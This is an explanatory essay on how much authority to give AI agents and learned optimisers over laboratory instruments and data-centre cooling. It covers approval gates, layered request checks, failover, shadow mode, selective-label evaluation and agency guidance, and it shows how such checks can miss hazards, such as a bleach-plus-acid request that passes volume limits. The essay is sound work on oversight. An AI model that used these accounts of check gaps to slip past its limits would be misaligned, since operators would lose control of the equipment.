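In one trial, a user asked for X-ray scattering from a thin polymer film at a shallow angle. The agent suggested 0.37° and proposed aligning the sample automatically, then taking images at 31 angles from 0.25° to 0.55°. The user confirmed the plan and watched the images arrive. The best signal came at about 0.45°, somewhat above the agent's first estimate but within the range it had proposed to scan.

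Four layers restrict what can happen:

- Mechanical stops and motor controllers prevent movements outside the safe physical range.
- The control software and the queue server enforce limits on motors and X-ray energy, and check that devices are available.
- The agent asks for clarification if a request is incomplete, and proposes a correction if it makes no physical sense.
- The user can change or reject a plan beforehand and interrupt it while it runs.

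Suppose a user asks for a manganese absorption scan at an X-ray energy of 25 keV. The agent looks up manganese in an established database, finds that the scan should be near 6.5 keV and proposes a corrected range. If the agent missed the error, the lower layers should still refuse the scan, because the beamline works only between 2.45 and 12 keV. But if the user had asked for 8 keV, the lower layers would have let the useless scan through, because their role is to protect the equipment, and only the agent or the user could have caught the mistake.

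According to the paper's summary, a user must approve each plan before it runs, and in the trials users confirmed the proposed parameters. Its safety section says only that execution "can require" approval. If approval is an optional setting, the beamline also needs a rule about who may switch it off, as with the modes of the Kubernetes autoscaler.

Approval also takes up some of the time that the agent saves. In another trial, the agent prepared 61-step scans for manganese, cobalt, nickel, copper and zinc in about one minute. An experienced user needed about four minutes to look up the energies and write the same plans by hand. A user who then spent three minutes checking the agent's plans would save nothing, although someone who could not write the plans would still benefit. The comparison involved one user and one task, and the measurements took equally long either way.

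In simulation only, the team also tested whether the same request would work at different beamlines. The agent chose an energy and a detector distance for a beamline where both could vary, and kept the existing values for one where both were fixed. When a user asked the fixed-energy beamline for a scan near copper's absorption energy, the agent produced no plan and explained that it could not do this. These refusals depend on each beamline's local description being correct. If staff replace a detector and forget to update its limits, the agent will plan for the old one.

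### Toronto: one approval for a whole campaign

Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto ask a researcher to approve a campaign once, and their agent then works without the researcher deciding on each run. They also replayed data from a live campaign on a real instrument with different budgets.

The team wanted to find the best oxidant for turning *p*-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into the dye 4,4′-dimethylazobenzene. The agent proposed the 28-sample plate that the replay later reused, and chemists reviewed the design. People prepared the plate by hand, stopped the reactions after 16 hours and loaded the samples into an instrument that separates the substances in a mixture and helps identify them by mass. From then on, the agent could choose which sample to measure next, but it could not mix anything.

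Before a campaign can start, a researcher sees a card showing its objective, measurement method, budget and permitted samples, and approves or rejects it. A separate switch, "Agent execution", lets the agent act on its own. The software then checks each request in stages:

1. The agent's service on the laboratory server compares the request with the approved limits and checks the switch and the emergency stop.
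2. The record system confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer confirms that the method is approved, nobody else is using the instrument and the queue has room.

The agent cannot approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the history of its actions. The agent's service enforces the injection budget, so this limit is less independent of the agent than the list of approved methods, which the instrument's computer enforces. A fault in the service could affect both the requests and the count of injections, but the instrument's computer would still refuse an unapproved method.

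The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room during the campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all within the first 52 minutes.

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| "Agent execution" was switched off | 1 |
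| The instrument's queue of 20 runs was full | 1 |

Most tool calls, such as those that read files or analyse data, do not use the instrument, so 12 out of 465 is a poor measure of how often the agent's requests to use it were faulty. The agent submitted 31 injections in total during the campaign and the period before it.

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent changed its approach. When the execution switch was off, for example, it posted its request in the shared project room, where the researcher could review it and turn the switch on. Most of the other refusals prevented duplicate work or clashes over the instrument. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or tried to exceed the budget. That is a good sign, but it means the campaign did not test those two checks.

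The agent's longest period without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. If someone had needed to approve every injection, the instrument would probably have stood idle for much of that time.

#### A limit changed outside the approval process

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without a second approval. The agent could still choose the order and decide which measurements to repeat, but it could no longer skip samples it considered uninformative.

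The change was harmless, and the person who made it was entitled to do so, but it shows that anyone with write access to that record could have changed the limit. A short amendment form would let a researcher change a limit quickly while preserving the old value, the new one and the reason. Without such a form, people with a good reason to change a limit learn to work around the approval process, and later readers of the records may not be able to tell a legitimate change from a mistake.

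The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it never needed the higher limit. The instrument performed another 12 outside the campaign, for a total of 32, but these did not count towards the limit. Eleven were single injections made before the campaign was approved, and one was a blank run made while the method was being developed. A laboratory that wants to cap all use of an instrument has to count such runs too.

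#### What the agent found

The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 samples. The agent flagged the other two as likely failures to transfer the sample to the measurement plate. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength made the most product, about 30 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The best samples from three other oxidant systems each made about 7 to 8 per cent as much product as the permanganate sample, and their results were too close together to rank reliably.

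To check these results, Liu and colleagues had three organic chemists review the agent's identification of the product, made a pure sample of the compound for comparison, and used the instrument maker's software, which gave a similar ranking. The overall winner is therefore fairly secure on this plate, although the team ran each reaction only once. The checks on the agent's requests could not have provided this assurance, because a permitted measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

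After the last injection, the researcher asked the agent to measure the two failed samples again. The agent resubmitted one, but the instrument's computer rejected the request because someone was operating the instrument directly. The laboratory's rule about who controls the instrument therefore protected a person's work from the agent even after the campaign had ended.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested in a live run. It is designed to block new submissions and prevent the agent from resuming, but it lets an injection already under way finish. That is reasonable for a measurement lasting a few minutes. A laboratory that gave an agent control of a heated reaction would also need a way to make the reaction safe.

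### What the designs share and where they differ

| | Brookhaven, 2025 | Beamline 5.3.1 | Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | Points to measure on a wafer | Operations, their order and their settings | The next sample and any repeats |
| What stays out of its reach | Interlocks and measurements not on the list | Direct motor commands and undefined operations | Direct instrument commands and approval of its own campaign |
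| Who sets the limits | The facility, with scientists setting each agent's role | Beamline staff, with users reviewing plans | The researcher for each campaign, and the laboratory for its methods |
| What a person agrees to | Which agents may add to the queue | Each plan | The whole campaign |

In all three laboratories, an agent's output becomes a request to a separate service that people also use. One practical advantage over connecting the agent directly to the equipment is that the service can prevent clashes between people and agents and keep one record of what both have done. The agents also work with a limited set of actions, so the software can refuse anything outside that set without judging the agent's reasons.

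The laboratories differ mainly in how often a person makes a decision. Reviewing every plan is manageable at beamline 5.3.1 because one plan can contain dozens of measurements. The same rule would have defeated the purpose of automation at Brookhaven, where a diffraction measurement took seconds. Toronto's single approval allowed long unattended periods, but it also made the wording of the campaign and the procedure for changing it more important.

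These laboratories do not show which arrangement is best, because each team tested its own system, the tasks differed, and no team compared two forms of approval on the same experiment. The agents' work was also fairly low-risk. In these demonstrations they chose how to measure samples that people had already made, so most mistakes would have wasted instrument time. An agent that mixes chemicals or grows organisms can make more serious mistakes.

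### Checks that do not recognise a dangerous experiment

Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical. The software can confirm that a sample is registered, a method is approved and an injection remains in the budget, but these checks don't show whether the experiment is hazardous. In their campaign, chemists reviewed the design for hazards before anyone prepared the plate.

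The gap would matter more if the agent also controlled the mixing. Bleach was one of the reagents on the Toronto plate, and it releases toxic chlorine gas when mixed with acid. Suppose a robot may dispense up to 50 mL from any bottle on its shelf, and an agent requests 40 mL of bleach followed by 40 mL of acid. Both requests are within the volume limit, the robot is free and the budget has room, so the kind of check used in these laboratories would pass them. The same problem arises in biology, where a robot can confirm that a DNA sample fits on a plate without any information about what the DNA would make a cell produce.

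A rule against that one pair of chemicals would help, but someone has to think of each dangerous combination. Six bottles can form 15 pairs, before counting mixtures of three or more, different temperatures or the order of mixing. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate AI agent for chemical safety, El Agente Seguro, to assess hazards before a researcher approves the campaign's limits. This timing makes sense because a researcher who approves a list of reagents and a range of volumes is agreeing to every mixture they allow.

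## Cooling plants: from recommendations to direct control

Each of those laboratories tested a single arrangement, but Google has run a cooling optimiser in both modes. It began making recommendations to the operators of Google's data centres in 2016. By August 2018, when Google announced the change, the optimiser directly controlled the cooling at several of them.

### 2016: operators apply the settings

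Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the first system. DeepMind and Google's data centre team trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the system's recommendations within the plant's operating limits.

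The team tested the system at a live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off. With them on, the site used 40 per cent less energy for cooling. Evans and Gao describe this saving both as consistent and as "up to 40 percent", and their graph shows one typical day.

Cooling accounts for only part of a data centre's electricity use. If the computers draw 10,000 kW and the PUE is 1.12, the building draws 11,200 kW, of which 1,200 kW is overhead such as cooling and electrical losses. Evans and Gao report a 15 per cent reduction in overhead, which in this example would save 180 kW, lowering the PUE to about 1.10 and the building's total electricity use by 1.6 per cent.

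Later accounts have inflated these figures. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports a 15 per cent improvement in PUE itself across Google's global fleet. That would reduce a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because the whole building would be using less electricity than the computers inside it.

The system in the 2016 graph advised operators, although the graph labels the hours with recommendations as "ML Control" (ML stands for machine learning). Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

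### Why Google removed the human step

The idea of direct control came from the operators' feedback. They said the recommendations had taught them some better practices but took too much effort and supervision to apply. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

One of the new practices was to spread the cooling load over more equipment. This saves electricity because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A fan at half speed needs only about an eighth of the power, so two of them move about as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the electricity. Once operators have learned a rule like this, they can keep using it with the optimiser switched off, but they would have to work out again how to adjust the whole plant each time the weather or the computers' workload changes.

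Google did not report in either post how many recommendations the operators rejected, or how often they were right to. Those numbers would have been the best evidence of how useful the operators' review was. The new system needed something to replace that review if operators had been catching a dangerous setting every month, but not if they had rejected only good settings.

If operators had needed to approve each change, they might well have refused some good ones. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) summarises a report about a data centre in the American Midwest, where the AI system changed the cooling plant's settings during a tornado watch. The operators found the change counterintuitive, but closer examination showed that it saved energy in those conditions. An operator who had to approve it beforehand could easily have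 said no. However, a dangerous setting would have looked just as strange, so surprise alone is a poor guide to which changes to refuse.

### The eight safeguards

In the 2018 system, a program in the cloud takes a snapshot of the plant's sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends its choice to the data centre. The local control system checks the instructions and applies them without waiting for an operator's approval. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which fall into three groups by function.

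| Purpose | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a bad action | Uncertainty estimation | The program discards actions in which it has low confidence |
| Stop a bad action | Two-layer verification | The cloud program and the local control system each test the action against limits |
| Detect a problem | Continuous monitoring | The system watches for violations of the safety constraints |
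| Detect a problem | Constant communication | The cloud program and the plant stay in contact |
| Restore ordinary control | Automatic failover | The plant moves to a neutral state after a violation |
| Restore ordinary control | Smooth transfer | The plant avoids sudden changes during a failover |
| Restore ordinary control | Backup rules | The site's ordinary rules run the plant when AI control ends |
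| Restore ordinary control | Human override | An operator's command supersedes any AI action |

Gamble and Gao do not say what constant communication is for, but its most likely purpose is to reveal a lost connection, as a watchdog timer does.

Only the first two safeguards work before an action reaches the equipment. Automatic failover, like BCOOLER's return to the ordinary rules after a violation, comes too late to prevent the violation.

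The move from recommendations to direct control changed what human override involved. In 2016, a recommendation had no effect until an operator acted on it. In 2018, the system's actions took effect unless an operator noticed a problem and stepped in, and a new action could arrive every five minutes.

When operators leave AI control, the site's ordinary rules take over, so those rules have to work. After a year of AI control, the rules may not account for chillers added during that time, and operators may be out of practice with the rules. An owner could check for both problems by running the plant on its ordinary rules for a day each month, which would also provide fresh figures to compare with AI control.

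### Verification in the cloud and on site

The cloud program checks its instructions against a list of safety constraints written by the data centre operators. When the instructions arrive, the local control system checks them again against its own constraints.

The second test has the advantages of any check outside the optimisation service. For example, if a technician shuts down a chiller just after the cloud program takes its snapshot, a local system that tracks which chillers are available can refuse an action that needs that chiller.

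Gamble and Gao emphasise that operators keep full control of the operating boundaries, so a change to the cloud program should not be able to widen the limits on site.

### Why the savings do not show which mode is better

Gamble and Gao measured the performance of direct control in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton means removing heat at a rate of about 3.5 kW. The system used 12 per cent less electricity per ton than the historical baseline at launch, and about 30 per cent less after nine months. With a hypothetical baseline of 0.60 kW per ton, it would have used 0.53 kW per ton at launch and 0.42 after nine months.

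The reported savings of 40 per cent from advice and 30 per cent from direct control do not show which saved more, because they were measured differently. The 40 per cent came from switching recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30 per cent is an average against past performance "before AI control". Gamble and Gao do not say whether operators were already following recommendations during that earlier period. If they were not, direct control saved 30 per cent in total, less than advice did. If they were, and had already cut energy use by 40 per cent, a further 30 per cent cut would leave 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the original use, a total saving of 58 per cent.

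When Google moved from recommendations to direct control, it also confined the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety and planning to widen the range later. This was sensible, because an operator could no longer judge each unusual setting before it took effect. But any difference in savings between the two modes could come from the narrower range instead of the change in control.

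The rise from 12 to 30 per cent is also hard to interpret, because some of it may have come from the seasons. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to additional data, and the number of training examples did grow from about 12 million to more than 80 million. However, their graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018 and shows a trailing twelve-month average. The first points probably reflect only a short period of AI control, while the last ones include a whole winter. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, was impressed that the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal.

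A fair test would run one plant under the same limits throughout, alternating between operators applying the recommendations and software applying them automatically. Neither post reports such a test.

A simulation gives some idea of how much of the energy saving might be lost under tighter limits. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, modelled the water cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, using operating data from 2023. The real pumps ran at fixed speeds, with a higher flow in summer than in winter, and moved 2.9 times as much water as safe cooling required. Choosing the best flow and water temperature throughout the year would have saved 30.1 per cent of the energy. When they also limited how quickly the equipment could change, the saving was still 27.8 per cent. A narrower operating range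 is a different kind of limit and could reduce the saving by more, especially in a plant that wastes less to begin with.

### What Google has said since

Google seems to have published little about the data centre system since 2018. Electronics Cooling's *dcim and deepmind take 2 ai to control googles data center cooling* (2018) noted that much of the company's data remained unpublished. Jadhav and Liu mention that critics later faulted the 40 per cent figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The more detailed study by Luo and colleagues concerned commercial buildings.

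Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a current page about its data centres, gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025, compared with 1.54 in an industry survey. It does not mention AI control of cooling. Efficient buildings and equipment also lower PUE, so the figure does not show how much the optimiser contributes or whether it still controls the cooling directly.

### A controller trained on old records

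Ullah and colleagues conclude that the research literature has a similar gap, because the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from working plants. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more detailed exceptions. During 2024 the team tested a controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, which housed the computers of a large video-sharing website. Each room had 10 or 11 units that used cold water to chill the air they blew towards the servers. The controller set the units' fan speeds and water valves every five minutes.

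In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns its rule from records of past operation, without trying anything on the plant. Here the records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. They contained only a narrow range of settings, because the ordinary controllers had rarely used any others. The training therefore discouraged actions unlike those in the records. To improve predictions for unfamiliar settings, the team also required the model's forward and backward predictions in time to agree, a principle taken from physics.

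The company running the data centre first let the team control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. Until then, the other units stayed under their usual PID controllers, simple feedback loops that respond to the gap between the measured and target temperatures.

When the controller ran four units in May, the rooms' cooling units used 14 to 18 per cent less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than on nearby days under PID control. When it ran all the units, the saving was 20 to 21 per cent, but those runs took place in October and November and were compared with PID control in May. The 21 per cent comes from a single day. Zhan and colleagues also compared two weeks of their controller, using four units, with the following two weeks of PID control, and their controller was more efficient at every level of server load. The saving is therefore fairly well established,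 but its size with all the units is less certain.

These figures cover only the air-cooling units. In the first room, their power fell from about 24.5 to 19.7 kW, while the servers used more than 550 kW. The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could have moved some of the work to the pumps and chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in the pumps' speed or the temperature of the incoming water.

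The controller's protection against overheating was weaker than Google's. During training, a penalty in the score discouraged temperatures above the limit but did not prohibit them. In operation, the system wrote its commands directly to the cooling units. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may not be enough in some conditions.

The paper describes no procedure for overriding the controller and no automatic fallback. The data centre's management decided which units the controller could use, and the team returned units to PID control between experiments, so somebody could evidently switch it off. The paper does not explain what would have happened if the controller had failed at night while running every unit in a room.

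To avoid abrupt changes, the system averaged each new command with the previous four. This could also have slowed its response to an emergency. If the controller had raised its fan speed command from 50 to 100 per cent, the units would have received 60, 70, 80, 90 and then 100 per cent, reaching full speed 20 minutes after the first increase.

The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking the 25 °C limit for the air supplied to the servers. This is encouraging, but a controller that broke the limit once every four weeks on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of running that long without breaking it. In the team's small test room, two other learned controllers kept energy use low but let the air get too warm. That is a good reason to put a separate check between any learned controller and the equipment.

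*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with checks of this kind. It tests learned control policies in a digital twin, a simulation updated with real readings, and includes verification by an expert. In tests on a real data centre's cooling system, it saved up to 4.09 per cent compared with conventional control. The plant and the baseline differ from those in the Chinese trial, so the smaller saving does not show how much the checks reduce savings. The paper also cites surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024.

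### Amazon: 10,000 units and settings typed by hand

An economiser saves energy by drawing outside air into a building's cooling system when that air is cool and dry enough. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes Amazon's optimiser for more than 10,000 rooftop cooling units at over 200 sites. Every hour, the optimiser calculates two setpoints, the highest temperature and heat content at which a unit should use outside air.

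Despite its scale, the system only recommends setpoints. A web page displays them alongside the potential savings, and building operators review them and type them in. Operators can therefore reject a recommendation by doing nothing. If the system fails, the units presumably keep their current setpoints, which in standard practice follow fixed guidelines for each region.

Cui and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the manual step. The first is security, because a connection to the control system would also give access to more critical setpoints, including some that could disable a unit completely. A request check like the lookup table in NE 178 could reduce this risk by accepting changes only to the two economiser setpoints. The second reason is that operators do not yet trust a new and complicated algorithm. A request check would not solve that problem by itself.

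Amazon probably loses much of the benefit because of the manual step. If operators spent ten seconds an hour on each of 10,000 units, the work would take 667 hours a day. They almost certainly don't do this, so many of the hourly recommendations must go unused. Cui and colleagues expect the full savings only when operators allow more of the setpoints to change automatically.

Amazon has not released the live results. Cui and colleagues report that the optimiser used 5 per cent less power than the standard guidelines, but that figure comes from one month of historical data for a single unit. A second version of the paper lists the average power as 270.4 under the guidelines and 266.5 with the optimiser, a difference of 1.4 per cent.

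Amazon has gone further in another project, where the system adjusts the equipment's settings itself throughout the day. Construction Digital's *AWS' Mission to Reduce the Environmental Impact of Buildings* describes this system, which Amazon's cloud division developed with Trane and BrainBox AI for grocery warehouses.

### Real-time optimisers in refineries and chemical plants

Refineries and chemical plants had to choose between the two modes long before data centres did. Their real-time optimisers typically use equations from physics and chemistry instead of neural networks. A typical program waits for the plant to settle, adjusts its model to match the current readings, and calculates the most profitable temperatures, pressures and flows. In advisory mode, operators enter these values themselves, and in closed-loop mode, a form of direct control, the program sends them to the plant's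 controllers.

Google's operators wanted direct control because following advice took too much work. In a refinery, direct control can also create work. Suppose a refinery changes to a different crude oil every 12 hours and takes 8 hours to settle. The optimiser can act for only 4 hours in every 12. If it moves several setpoints at once, it may unsettle the plant again shortly before the next change of oil. The operator has to deal with the disturbance, so she has a good reason to switch the optimiser off. She also has a good reason to switch it off if the equipment has changed since an engineer last updated the model.

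An optimiser that saves 3 per cent in closed-loop mode saves only 1 per cent on average if operators switch it off two-thirds of the time. In advisory mode, the same program would save 1.5 per cent if operators applied its settings half the time.

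## When an optimiser should be given authority

As the refineries show, direct control can save less than advice, so an owner needs good reasons to move a service from one mode to the other. The usual candidate is a service that has advised the plant for a while and done it well. The argument for promoting it has five premises:

1. Its advice has been good.
2. Its record as an adviser will carry over to direct control.
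3. The limits on it cover the serious harms.
4. People can take back control in time.
5. The gain is worth the risk that remains.

A good record directly supports only the first premise, and even there it is weaker evidence than it looks.

### A record with the bad advice filtered out

Suppose the cooling service made 200 suggestions over a summer. The operator refused 30 and applied 170, of which 3 overheated the hall, a failure rate of under 2 per cent. Under direct control, the plant would have applied all 200. The log doesn't record what the 30 refused suggestions would have done, so the failure rate could then have been anywhere from 1.5 per cent (3 in 200), if all 30 were harmless, to 16.5 per cent (33 in 200), if all 30 would have overheated the hall.

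Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans. When the software and a loan officer disagreed, the company could tell which was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

The results of suggestions that the operator accepted may not reliably show an owner what would have happened with similar ones that the operator refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the person deciding may have seen something that nobody recorded. If the operator accepted water at 11 °C on Monday and refused it on Tuesday because a pump sounded odd, the two log entries may look identical, but Monday's result is weak evidence of what would have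 happened on Tuesday.

A court experiment shows how much an owner can still learn. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released. The judge received a scoring formula's recommendation in randomly selected cases. The judge's decision differed from the formula's in about 30 per cent of cases when the judge did not see the recommendation and 25 per cent when the judge did. Seeing the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

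The formula never decided cases by itself, so its accuracy alone can only be placed within a range. In most disagreements, the judge released someone without a deposit when the formula recommended against it, and the court could see what that person did next. The outcome was missing only when the judge required a deposit and the formula recommended release without one. This happened in 9.4 per cent of hearings where the judge did not have the recommendation and 7.4 per cent where the judge did. The resulting range was narrow enough to show that the formula, which did little harm as an adviser, would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime if it had replaced the judge.

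Unlike the court, the owner of a cooling plant can try many of the refused suggestions. Suppose the operator refused 20 of the 30 only because they looked odd, and the other 10 because she thought them dangerous. The plant could run the 20 odd ones for an hour each, with staff watching and the fallback controller ready. If one of them overheats the hall, the failure rate for all 200 suggestions is between 2 and 7 per cent (4 to 14 failures). The 10 she thought dangerous should stay untried, and her reasons for refusing them may belong in the safety limits.

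### What shadow mode leaves out

Another way to avoid the filter is shadow mode, a trial in which the optimiser computes actions on live data but the plant only records them, so the record includes every suggestion, good or bad. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a trial for controllers of liquid-cooled data centres and describes it as risk-free. The trial does not put the equipment at risk, but an owner can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

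Suppose the water is at 9 °C, the warmest air in the hall is at 25.3 °C, and the optimiser suggests raising the water to 11 °C. The existing controller keeps the water at 9 °C. Five minutes later the hall is still at 25.3 °C, and the optimiser suggests 11 °C again. After a month, the log contains thousands of suggestions, all calculated for a hall that the existing controller kept cool. If the water had been raised to 11 °C, the hall might have reached 26.5 °C, and the log does not show what the optimiser would have suggested next.

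In an open-loop test, self-driving software plans a route through recorded traffic but does not drive. In a closed-loop test, it drives, usually in a simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests score the software in situations that an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations that the software itself caused.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. An older open-loop score, based on the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, did not reliably predict how seven systems ranked when they drove (rank correlation −0.36, not statistically significant). A newer score that counts collisions and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. One system still fell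 from third place to fifth because it drove so cautiously that it lost points for slowness. The study also suggests that small errors compound once the software is driving.

The exact correlations may not hold up because they come from so few systems, and cooling plants differ from cars. Still, the comparison suggests choosing the measurements in a shadow trial with care. Counting how often the optimiser agrees with the existing controller resembles the older driving score, and it is a poor measure because an optimiser that always agreed would save nothing. The owner learns more by counting how many suggestions the request check would have refused and how often the service failed to answer in time. The owner can also compare the service's temperature predictions with the readings at the settings the plant ran. If those predictions are poor, the owner has little reason to trust its predictions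 for unfamiliar settings.

None of this fully establishes the second premise. Only direct control can show how the plant and the optimiser respond to each other, so the best reply to the objection is to keep that control brief, limited in scope and easy to reverse.

### Promising safety only under stated conditions

Owners cannot prove that their list of limits covers all serious harms, which is a major problem for the third premise. An owner can instead make the weaker claim that the service has passed its tests in certain stated conditions, and give it authority only in those conditions.

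*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) puts such conditions into a "deployment contract". The contract specifies the mix of normal and difficult conditions that the controller must handle, the highest acceptable chance of failure, how reliable the test must be, and which fallback controller will take over. The software tests the controller in simulation, with added problems such as sensor noise and delays, and estimates its chance of failure under the contract. It then raises the estimate by a margin calibrated on 500 other controllers whose simulated failure rates are known.

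Suppose the contract allows a 5 per cent chance of failure and the margin is 2 percentage points. A controller with an estimated failure chance of 2 per cent passes, because adding the margin gives 4 per cent. A controller with an estimate of 7 per cent fails outright. If the estimate is 4 per cent, adding the margin gives 6 per cent, so the software abstains and the plant stays with its fallback controller.

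In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the controllers that this method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The mathematical guarantee is looser. It limits the chance of approving an unsafe controller to 10 per cent, and only if the new controller comes from the same population as the 500. An owner who tries 20 controllers and submits the most impressive one may violate that assumption. The guarantee also doesn't cover conditions missing from the contract, such as a flooded pump room, so the plant still needs cut-outs that work whatever the cause.

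### Taking back control in time

The fourth premise often fails because a correction takes effect too late. Suppose the service makes a mistake when the hall is at 25.3 °C, and the air then warms by 0.2 °C a minute. The hall reaches its limit of 27 °C in 8.5 minutes. If the operator takes 3 minutes to notice and 4 to work out what is wrong, and colder water takes another 4 to have an effect, the hall will have reached 27.5 °C before it starts to cool.

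A faster alarm would help a little, but an automatic handover, as in the Simplex architecture, would be better. People would still make the slower decisions, such as whether to give the service its authority back. The premise would then depend on the monitor and the fallback controller working, rather than on an operator being alert at night. Engineers can test the monitor and controller by deliberately triggering a handover.

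### Is the gain worth it?

Promoting an optimiser from advice to direct control gains only the extra saving over advice, though people often mistakenly count the whole saving. If advice already saves 60 kW and direct control would save 80 kW, promotion saves another 20 kW, worth about €26,000 a year at €0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If an overheated hall would cost €500,000, promotion is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of overheating by less than about 5.3 percentage points.

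No trial of ordinary length can show that the added risk is so small. Even if nothing else could cause an accident, the plant would have to run for about 57 years without an accident to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly rate is below 5.3 per cent. A supplier with 57 plants could collect as many plant-years in one year, but those plants might all run the same software and share its faults.

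The owner can get around this by reducing the cost of an accident, which is much easier to measure than a tiny probability. If a separate cut-out limits the damage to €20,000, the same €26,000 a year covers more than one accident annually, so the fifth premise is easiest to defend where mistakes are cheap and reversible. Where a single mistake could kill someone, the calculation gives little support for promotion, because the saving would have to justify a risk that nobody can estimate well. The owner should also count the staff time that promotion frees, which was the main attraction for Google's operators.

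### The agencies' advice: limit direct control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment, mainly machine learning and language models, though the agencies say it may also apply to older statistical methods.

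Three recommendations bear directly on promotion:

- Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.
- They should send data out of the plant's network for the AI system to use, instead of giving the system standing access to the network.
- They should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example if the AI's outputs fall below safety or performance requirements.

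The agencies give reasons to doubt several of the premises. Problems with an AI system in active control "can escalate before operators become aware of them", and staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A connection into the plant also gives attackers another way in. The guidance adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. According to the US National Security Agency's press release (NSA, 2025), the general test is that owners should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

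The guidance is cautious but voluntary, and it allows for AI systems that change how equipment operates. For those, it recommends safety thresholds and other points at which a person can intervene. Its preference for sending data outward best suits advisory mode, because a service with direct control needs some way to send its suggestions back. But CISA also accepts "brokered" designs, in which an intermediary passes on what each side needs. A request check at the plant could be that intermediary, if the service has no other way to reach the equipment.

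The recommendation to keep a human in the loop is harder to assess. The agencies cite the slow response of some AI systems as one reason for it, but a human makes the loop slower still. They also warn about overreliance on AI, but automation bias affects people who approve suggestions as much as people who monitor them. The guidance does not report how often human review has prevented accidents. Its caution makes most sense for infrastructure that thousands of people depend on, where an owner can reasonably give up some savings to avoid a small risk of serious harm. The same advice would be too strict for an optimiser that adjusts the lenses on a laboratory instrument.

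### How much freedom to give a biased adviser

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1980s, in which an owner decides how much freedom to give an adviser who knows more but wants something slightly different. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out the standard version, which comes from Bengt Holmström. The best setting is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the adviser knows it. The owner's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the best one. The adviser wants a setting higher than the best one by a fixed amount b, called the bias.

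In the cooling plant, 0 could stand for water at 5 °C and 1 for water at 15 °C. A supplier that earns a share of the electricity savings might want the water 1 °C warmer than is best for the plant, which makes b = 0.1.

With no advice, the owner's best choice is the middle, 0.5. The average loss is then 1/12, or 0.083.

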